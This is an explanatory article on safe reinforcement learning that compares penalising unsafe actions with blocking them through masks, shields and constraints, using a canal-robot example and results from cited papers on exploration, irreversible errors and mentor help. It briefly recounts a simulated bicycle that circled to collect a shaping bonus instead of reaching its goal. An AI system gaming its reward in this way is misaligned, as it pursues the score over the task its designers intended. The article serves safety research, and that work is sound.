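# Penalising Unsafe Actions or Blocking Them: Must a Reinforcement Learning Agent Experience Harm to Learn to Avoid It?

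## What is the difference between penalising an unsafe action and blocking it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time, without being shown the correct action. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft and to control robots. Outside a simulator, some of an agent's errors do harm, as when a robot injures somebody or a controller damages a power grid.

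A designer can discourage unsafe actions with a penalty, which takes away reward whenever the agent commits one, or block them with a hard constraint, which stops the action from happening whatever the agent prefers. The choice matters most while the agent is still learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this kind of research, came with the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

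An agent works in steps. At step $t$ it observes the state $S_t$ of its surroundings, takes an action $A_t$, and receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ along with the next state. The formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The agent's objective is the discounted return, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

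$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 0, the less a distant reward counts.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and follows its policy from then on. An agent with exact Q-values for the best policy could take the highest-valued action every time. A learning agent starts without these values and improves its estimates through exploration, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know.

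One common rule for it, ε-greedy choice, takes the best-known action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. Another is the softmax policy, which gives each action a score $l_a$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_b e^{l_b}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every action with a finite score keeps some chance of being the next one.

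### A robot beside the water

Suppose a delivery robot stands on a grid cell on the west bank of a canal one cell wide, and its goal is directly opposite on the east bank. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, every other step earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot can move north along the bank towards a bridge, south or west onto more dry land, or east into the canal. The canal is shallow enough to drive through, so the robot can reach the goal in two moves through the water or four over the bridge. The task reward doesn't account for water damage, so an agent that learns this task well will drive into the canal. Under the best policy, the Q-value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for east and $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ for north.

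The simplest remedy is to replace the reward $r$ of any step that ends in the water with $r - c$. With $c = 5$ the Q-value of east drops to $-5 + 9 = 4$, well under the 7.29 for north, and a robot with correct Q-values takes the bridge. (Some papers use other words for this; Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call negative rewards "punishments".)

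The penalty changes the robot's expected return from each move, but not which moves it can make. On the first visit to the bank, when all four scores are equal, a softmax policy chooses east with probability 0.25, with or without the penalty. If training later pushes the score of east 4 points below the other three, that probability falls to about 0.006, or one visit in 165. Under ε-greedy choice with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it stays at one visit in 40, however low east's Q-value falls. So the robot can still make the unsafe move at every stage of training, and it receives the penalty only when it falls.

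Blocking works on the choice directly. Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 if it is not. The blocked policy, in the form that Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give it, is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, m(s,a)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, m(s,b)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. At the canal $m$ is 0 for east and 1 for the rest, so east goes from 0.25 to 0 and each of the other moves from 0.25 to one third. If $m$ is 0 for every action, the formula has nothing to divide by, and Shperberg and colleagues fall back on a default policy.

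This is action masking. Programmers usually implement it by replacing the forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$, just before the softmax (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). The softmax then gives that action a probability of effectively zero, so the robot would stay dry even if the network had given east the highest of the four scores.

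A shield is the more general device. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a mechanism that prevents agents from executing unsafe actions, and Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put it. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A shield placed after the agent lets it choose freely, then corrects every unsafe choice and no others.

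*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines minimal interference precisely. If the agent chooses an allowed action, the shielded policy takes it. If the action is not allowed, the paper's implementation replaces it with the allowed action that has the highest Q-value. At the canal, a shield of this kind would receive "east" and send "north" to the wheels. A shield placed before the agent can be the same thing as a mask. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the software passes the shield to the agent at every training step as a list of true/false values, one per action.

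While a mask or a shield is in place, the robot cannot make the unsafe move, either during training or afterwards. This assumes that the designer of the block knew where the water was.

The third design, the expected-cost constraint, sounds like a block and behaves much more like a penalty. It keeps a cost signal $C_t$ apart from the reward. In the Safety Gym environments the cost is by default 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

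$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t C_t\Big] \le d$$

with a limit $d$ that a human chooses. Set $d = 0.1$ at the canal, and a robot that falls in once every ten episodes, an episode being one complete run at the task, satisfies the constraint. The condition does not prohibit any individual violation, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out; it only holds the average down over many episodes. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise treats it as weaker than a condition that must hold at every time step.

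The usual way to enforce the limit shows how close this is to a penalty. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected cost. The standard method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[ J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) \big]$$

and alternates between improving the policy and updating $\lambda$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of a fall. It tends to rise while the robot falls in more often than $d$ permits and to sink when the robot stays under the limit.

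The baseline algorithm in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) is a simple form of penalising. It learns Q-values from $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts $\lambda$ at the end of each episode, so it uses $r - c$ with a penalty that changes during training. A large change in $\lambda$ forces the network to relearn all its Q-values, which takes time.

The designer can now state how many falls she will tolerate instead of guessing which $c$ produces that number. But the robot can still make the unsafe move, and setting $d = 0$ does not prevent this during training. Because costs are never negative, a policy that meets this limit never falls, but $\lambda$ increases only in response to falls that have already happened.

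The term "constrained RL" can refer to either blocking or penalising. Ray and colleagues use it broadly enough to include a human who overrides unsafe actions, but the constrained algorithms they test all work through penalty coefficients. An agent that a paper describes as constrained may well still be able to make all four moves.

### Why a safety penalty is not reward shaping in the strict sense

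People often classify penalties for unsafe actions as reward shaping, which is correct in the loose sense of the term (adding rewards or penalties to the task reward to guide learning). The term also has a strict sense, which is associated with a theorem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which additions to the reward leave the best policy unchanged.

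The question came from practice. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, illustrates it with a bicycle that receives a reward of 1 for every move and should ride to a goal. If someone adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, riding in a circle yields more reward than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported this behaviour in 1998. Their simulated bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded progress towards the goal but had not penalised riding away from it.

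The solution is to give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and to add, for a move from $s$ to $s'$, the amount

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof shows that the best achievable Q-values after the addition equal the old ones minus $\Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ depends on the state and not on the action, all four moves at the canal shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any addition without this form may produce a worse policy unless more is known about the environment.

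If the water penalty is written as a potential, with $\Phi = -5$ in the canal and 0 on land, driving into the canal adds $0.9 \times (-5) = -4.5$ to the reward. Driving out on the far side adds $0 - (-5) = +5$ one step later, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The two cancel, so going east is worth 9 again.

A penalty that keeps the robot dry must therefore deliberately break the theorem's condition, because it has to make going east worth less than going north. But if a fall ended the episode before the robot reached the goal, the task reward alone would already make the bridge the best route, and a penalty could only help the robot discover this sooner. Where the unsafe action earns more reward, though, the designer doesn't want a guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

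### Accidents, the finished policy, and speed

Penalties and blocks can be compared on at least three measures. The first is the total number of violations (unsafe actions executed or unsafe states reached) during learning, which are called training violations or, in some papers, catastrophes. The second is how often violations occur under the finished policy. The third is how many steps the agent needs to learn to do its task well, which is not itself a measure of safety.

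Ray and colleagues argue for a similar separation. They recommend reporting the final policy's task performance, its compliance with the constraint, and the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of training steps. The cost rate makes runs of different lengths comparable, but they concede that a much longer run can hide early harm by averaging it over more steps. A hundred falls give a rate of 1 per cent over 10,000 steps but 0.01 per cent over a million, and the robot's owner pays for a hundred repairs either way. When each accident matters, the total count is probably the better measure.

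Any of the three can easily occur without the others. A robot that learned from penalties may always use the bridge after training, but only after falling into the canal several hundred times. If a mask kept the robot out of the canal throughout training, it may drive in once somebody removes the mask, because nothing ever lowered its score for moving east.

A high reward does not show that an agent has learned to avoid harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared shielded agents with an unshielded one in a gridworld where slipping into lava carried a penalty of 1. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

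### Unsafe is not the same as invalid

Some of the most careful work on masks concerns actions that are merely invalid, meaning against a game's rules. Huang and Ontañón give the examples of walking into a wall and buying an item without enough gold. The game ignores such a move and continues. They are concerned about how many invalid actions there are. The strategy game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. In the small strategy game used in their experiments, a random pick on a 24-by-24 map has a 2 in 576 chance of selecting a usable unit.

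Invalid actions differ from unsafe ones. Suppose there is a wall on the west side of the delivery robot. Moving west is then invalid, so the robot stays where it is and loses a turn. Moving east is still valid, but it ruins the electronics. The game engine already has the information needed to mask west, whereas somebody has to find out about the water before masking east. Masking west doesn't lower the robot's best possible return, since bumping into a wall can't get it to the goal, but masking east lowers that return from 9 to 7.29. An agent that tries ten thousand invalid moves wastes ten thousand steps without breaking anything. Experiments on invalid actions are therefore good evidence about how fast an agent learns under a penalty or a mask, but they are evidence about accidents only by analogy.

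## Why can a penalty teach only after the unsafe action has been tried?

A model-free agent adjusts its values or its policy directly from the steps it has taken and the rewards they brought, without predicting where its actions will lead. A penalty is part of the reward, so the agent cannot learn from it until it has taken the unsafe action at least once. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, make this argument about agents without prior knowledge, but add that experience of a similar action may be enough for the agent to learn to avoid the unsafe one.

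### The penalty in the learning rule

Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, keeps an estimate of the Q-value for every state and action. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the algorithm changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the action's value as estimated from this step and the previous estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the algorithm closes. When the delivery robot drives north along the canal, the update changes only the value of north and does not include the water penalty $c$. The value of east changes only when the robot drives east.

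Policy-gradient methods are a little less tidy. They adjust the action probabilities themselves, and the simplest of them changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

For a softmax policy with one score per action, this adds $\alpha G_t(1 - \pi(A_t \mid S_t))$ to the score of the action the agent took and subtracts $\alpha G_t\,\pi(b \mid S_t)$ from the score of every other action $b$. Suppose all four moves have probability 0.25, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the robot goes north and crosses the bridge for a return of 7.29. The score of north rises by about 0.55, and the other three scores fall by about 0.18 each. So east becomes less likely even though the robot did not fall. But south and west become less likely by the same amount, and that amount would not change if the penalty for falling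 into the water were 5,000 instead of 5.

A thought experiment extends this to any learning rule. Suppose we run two copies of the robot with the same random numbers, one with $c = 0$ and the other with $c = 1000$. Until the first fall, both copies encounter the same states and receive the same rewards, so they make the same moves, and if they fall, they fall at the same step. The size of the penalty therefore cannot affect whether or when the first fall happens. This assumes that neither copy starts with any information about the water.

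### How many falls?

The number of falls after the first depends on how the robot explores. To count them, strip the canal down so that every move from the bank ends the episode, with a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. All values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first fall changes the value of east to

$$0 + 0.1 \times (-1 - 0) = -0.1$$

The other three moves still have a value of 0, so after one accident, a robot that always takes the highest-valued move never enters the water again.

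Under ε-greedy choice with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, though, the robot still goes east on one visit in 40, which makes about 250 falls in the next 10,000. Raising the penalty to 100 changes the value of east after the first fall from −0.1 to −10, and the robot still falls about 250 times, because a random pick ignores the values. (A softmax policy does choose a low-scoring move less often, so under that rule a larger penalty can reduce the later falls.)

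Reducing the random exploration works much better. If the robot picks a random move with probability $1/t$ on its $t$-th visit after the first fall, and a quarter of those picks are east, the expected number of further falls is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{10000} \frac{1}{t} \approx 2.4$$

Over a million visits it would be about 3.6, compared with 25,000 with constant exploration. The sum grows without limit, but very slowly. With $1/t^2$ it would stay below 0.42 however long the robot ran. But every other move that doesn't currently look best gets just as few random trials, so a robot that has settled on a poor route will probably keep it.

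### Staying dry without a fall

An agent may also avoid an unsafe action that it has never tried, sometimes by pure luck. Suppose that crossing the bridge earns 1 in the stripped-down example, and that the robot always takes the highest-valued move and breaks ties at random. If it tries north before east, the value of north rises above 0 and the robot goes north from then on. Either move is equally likely to come first, so half of these robots never fall. They have learned nothing about the water, because they never received the penalty and their value for east is still its initial 0. If a gate is later put across the bridge and bumping into it gives a small negative reward, the value of north will eventually drop below 0, and east will look as good as south or west.

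Generalisation is a more serious exception. A neural network does not keep a separate entry for each state. Each update changes parameters that all states share, as the update rule in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) shows. A fall into a garden pond can therefore lower the value of driving into a canal that the robot has never visited. The claim must then be that the agent needs to experience one hazard of each kind, where the kinds depend on what the network treats as similar. The fall into the pond may not teach the robot to avoid a frozen canal, for example, if the ice looks more like a road than a pond.

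Lipton and colleagues use generalisation deliberately by training a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. They subtract a multiple of its output from the target in the Q-learning update. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states just before it as examples of danger. The agent can then receive a penalty while it is still approaching the water. But the fear model has no examples of danger until the first catastrophe.

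An agent might also learn to avoid a harm by experiencing a milder one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but not fatal case of food poisoning, but leaves this kind of learning to future work. It would considerably weaken the claim that a penalty can teach only after the unsafe action has been tried, because the agent would need to experience some harm, but not the harm it must learn to avoid.

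Prior knowledge can remove the need for experience. If the designer knows the water is to the east and starts the value of east at −1 and the others at 0, a robot that never explores at random stays dry from its first move. If she doesn't know and starts every value at −1, the robot picks its first move at random and falls with probability 0.25. Its first dry move then gains value, and the robot repeats that move from then on, even if it leads south, away from the goal. Optimistic starting values are worse for safety. If every value starts at 2, more than any move can earn, each move the robot tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it tries all four in its first four visits and is certain to fall.

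In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give conditions under which pessimism can replace experience. In each round, their agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent observes only the reward of the choice it makes, so it cannot learn by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing earns a positive reward on the most familiar input, and that this reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input. Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and only where the data have not already shown that committing does harm. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per round (the reward it loses compared with the best possible choices) tends to zero.

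They also prove two negative results. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that one decision. Caution does not help when every input is far away. Suppose all $T$ inputs lie at distance $T$. If committing is harmful, a single attempt gives a regret of $LT - 1$. If it is harmless, abstaining throughout gives a regret of $T$. The agent cannot tell which case it is in without trying. So pessimism replaces experience only near something the agent already knows to be safe.

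How much an agent has to know beforehand depends on what it must guarantee. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can keep its constraint violation at zero, with arbitrarily high probability, if it starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin. If it knows only that such a policy exists, it can keep the total violation bounded but not at zero. The constraint is on expected cost, so even a policy with zero violation can cause an occasional accident.

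Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, count violations at every step and give the agent no safe action in advance. The agent receives a state's cost signal only on arriving there, so they conclude that zero violation is impossible. With $S$ states and $T$ steps, they prove that the total violation in the worst case is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$. Their algorithm, which starts by treating every action as safe, matches this up to logarithmic factors. If every unsafe state exceeds the safety limit by a clear margin, the bound on the algorithm's total violation no longer grows with $T$, apart from those factors. This is fairly encouraging for learning from costs, provided that the first violations are tolerable.

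An agent that must never have an accident may perform worse as a result. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) shows that a learner that must satisfy an unknown constraint in every round cannot try an action until its data show that the action is safe. If no amount of safe experience can show that the better actions are safe, and the best action the learner can certify falls short by $c^*$ per round, the learner loses at least $Tc^*$ over $T$ rounds. In the canal example, a robot that can't verify the bridge without driving on it stays on the west bank.

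### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The robot at the canal can fall 250 times because somebody pulls it out each time. Without that rescue, the problem is much harder. Plaut and Liévano-Karim's paper illustrates it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by choosing, and by then it is too late to use the evidence. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that researchers use to escape this problem into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help. Most theory assumes that errors are recoverable, either because the agent starts afresh after each episode or because it can get from any state to any other. That's reasonable for a video game but not for driving, where a fatal crash can't be made up for by driving well afterwards.

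Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove how badly thorough exploration can end without that assumption. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward in any computable environment approaches the best achievable from their current situation. This standard is lenient, since an agent in a trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could there. They also assume that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption).

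Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. For example, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because it would mean a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world.

The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it stops trying some plan after $n$ attempts, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen but in which attempt $n+1$ brings maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped at $n$ would do badly there, and the standard requires it to do well in every computable environment, so it cannot stop. If each attempt at a dangerous plan has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$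 of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, fewer than 1 per cent of agents survive 500 attempts.

A severe penalty doesn't help here, because the agent tries again in case the outcome is different this time. But the theorem applies only to asymptotically optimal agents, and many agents are not. Random exploration that shrinks as $1/t$ is not asymptotically optimal in general, since it can miss features of the environment that appear very rarely. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by their prior probability, is not asymptotically optimal either and may stop exploring.

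Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worthwhile, because its expected value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and trying again is no longer worth the lost reward. Such an agent can avoid a dangerous action without having tried it, but how safe it is depends on its prior.

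### Asking somebody who knows

Outside help gives the agent information about an action before anybody takes it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The guarantee covers only exploration, so poor generalisation can still lead Mentee to destruction when it acts on its own beliefs.

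Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. They started out believing that any cell might hold a trap, but they didn't know which cells did.

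Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how much help an agent needs, and call the problem "hopeless" if the agent can learn only by trying actions. In each round of their model, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in that round, and the agent's objective is to maximise the product of these probabilities over all $T$ rounds. The agent never observes a payoff, so it has no penalties to learn from.

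Instead it relies on similarity between inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the mentor has shown the agent what to do in a similar situation, copying that action here adds little risk.

Even so, help is not enough in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds, there are environments in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as $T$ grows, although the mentor would avoid it with certainty. They divide the inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action in each section independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 30,000 sections and $L = 1$, at least 29,000 sections never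 contain a question, and the agent can only guess there. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 120,000, but about half a million wrong guesses leave the agent with only a 2 per cent chance of avoiding it.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a family that the agent knows and that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. (Formally, the family has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the family can produce.) The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. The agent also asks the mentor for help whenever the current input is too far from every input on which it has seen the mentor choose the action it is about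 to take, which limits how bad each mistake can be. As the number of rounds grows, the added chance of catastrophe and the fraction of rounds with a question both tend to zero.

That fraction can shrink very slowly. For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the number of questions over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million rounds would need about 100,000 questions for one dimension and about 720,000 for ten.

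In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes in which some actions permanently close off parts of the environment and nobody resets the agent. Here the agent must also earn reward, and both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help tend to zero. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

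A mentor who demonstrates safe actions and a supervisor who blocks unsafe ones need different abilities. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking when the mentor can reliably recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. They doubt that mentors can always do this in complex environments. A mentor may never take a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise it when an agent begins it.

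## Does a larger penalty solve the problem?

A designer whose robot keeps driving into the canal will probably raise the penalty. This corrects the mistake if the old penalty was too small to make the bridge the best route. But if the robot falls in because it is still learning, whether a larger penalty helps depends on how the robot explores.

### How large must a penalty be for the best policy to be safe?

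At the canal, east is worth 9 before the penalty and north is worth 7.29, so the bridge becomes the best route once $c$ exceeds 1.71. Raising $c$ from 2 to 2,000 doesn't change the best policy. The threshold depends on how much the robot gains by going through the water. If the route over the bridge took 20 moves instead of four, north would be worth only 1.35, and $c$ would have to exceed 7.65.

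A designer usually doesn't know these values in advance. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty that is large enough whatever the routes are. They assume that the designer can list the unsafe states, such as a collision, but not the states from which a collision has become unavoidable. Their example of the second kind is a car that is moving too fast and is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. An action counts as unsafe if it leads to an accident or makes one unavoidable.

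The proof assumes that an accident follows any unsafe action within $H^*$ steps. After the accident, the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and receives $-C$ at every step. The best that an unsafe action can offer is therefore the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. With discounting, this adds up to

$$\frac{(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,C}{1-\gamma}$$

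After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, so that action is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the minimum reward. Every safe action beats every unsafe one if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10 and about 1.73 if $H^*$ is 100. If $H^*$ is 500, it must exceed about 151, because discounting shrinks the penalty to almost nothing by the time it arrives. The agent incurs $C$ at every step, so the equivalent single penalty on entering the unsafe state, $C/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 times larger, or about 11, 173 and 15,000.

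The bound assumes that every action has one certain outcome. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix, but it doesn't seem to work as written. They call an action $p$-irrecoverable if it leads to an accident with probability at least $p$ however well the agent acts afterwards, and they assume that such an action causes an accident within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. With rewards from 0 to 1, a penalty can satisfy their inequalities only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, which is impossible because, as they note, $q$ cannot exceed $p$. Raising the penalty doesn't help because it also lowers the value of actions they classify as safe, which may carry a risk of almost $p$. A guarantee would need a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions.

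The canal has the same problem if the bank is slippery. Suppose a move north ends in the water 1 per cent of the time. A penalty of 5 lowers the value of moving north by 0.05, which hardly matters. A penalty of 1,000 lowers it by 10, which is more than the whole trip is worth, so the best policy is to keep away from the bank and never reach the goal.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) does include chance in its main result. In its setting, rewards are not discounted, and every episode ends either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. A policy is safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. The paper illustrates the problem with a short chain of states in which every step gives a reward of −1. The goal is two steps from the start and the unsafe state is one step away, so without a further penalty the agent does best to end the episode early by entering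 the unsafe state. The goal becomes the better choice once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

Their general answer, the Minmax penalty, is the following reward for entering an unsafe state:

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\Big\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps until an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. So $D(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$ is roughly the most that an agent could gain in other rewards by accepting an accident.

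The controllability $K$ measures how much the agent's choices affect the outcome. For each pair of different policies, there is a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and $K$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The pairs presumably have to differ in safety, since two equally safe routes would make $K$ zero. $K$ is 1 if the agent controls the outcome completely and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes a matter of chance. If a careful choice lowers the probability of an accident by only 0.1, it reduces the expected penalty by only a tenth of the full penalty, so the penalty must be ten times as large as it would be under complete control. In the chain, $D$ is 2 and $K$ is 1, which gives the threshold of 2 again.

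Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the best policy is safe under any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty. They also claim that under any smaller penalty the best policy is unsafe, whatever the task rewards are, but a smaller penalty is sometimes enough. If the goal and the unsafe state in the chain trade places, reaching the goal is also the quickest way to end the episode, and the agent needs no extra penalty. Even in the original chain, a smaller penalty that used only controllability was enough when the outcomes were close to random.

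$D$ and $K$ are hard to measure, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from the values that the agent is already learning. It records the lowest and highest value estimates so far and subtracts the highest from the lowest. The reward for entering an unsafe state is either this difference or the lowest reward so far, whichever is lower. This treats $K$ as 1. If outcomes are partly random, each accident lowers the value estimates further and so increases the penalty. The agent therefore learns how severe the penalty should be partly by having accidents.

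In a small gridworld with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones made the agent take longer to settle on a policy. The estimated penalty was a good compromise between the two. Noise is one likely reason for the slowdown, since at their learning rate of 0.1, a single slip into the lava with a penalty of 5 moves a value estimate by about 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal. They rescaled the training times before plotting them, so the plot shows that large penalties slowed convergence but not by how much.

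### Does size reduce accidents during learning?

A larger penalty cannot prevent the first fall, and under ε-greedy choice with a constant $\varepsilon$ it doesn't reduce later falls either. Under the softmax rule, it can greatly reduce later falls. Suppose the robot in the stripped-down canal has a learning rate of 0.1, every other move is worth 0, and the robot uses its Q-values as softmax scores. With a penalty of 1, the value of east settles near −1 and the robot goes east on about one visit in nine, so it falls more than 1,000 times in 10,000 visits. With a penalty of 100, the first fall lowers the value of east to −10. The robot then goes east on about one visit in 66,000 and probably won't fall again in the next 10,000.

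Experiments show that a larger penalty can help. Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified a Safety Gym navigation task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained agents with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and compared this fixed penalty with the estimated Minmax penalty. The agents with the fixed penalty earned high returns but kept colliding, because they had learned to collect reward quickly on short, risky runs. The Minmax penalty greatly reduced the failure rate and the total number of failures over training, but it also lowered the return.

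Thomas and colleagues found something similar when they set $C$ by hand to different values. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations over training, but the agent took longer to learn to earn reward. Their agent learned a model of its surroundings and could receive penalties in imagined rollouts, so this result doesn't transfer directly to an agent that has to learn from real accidents.

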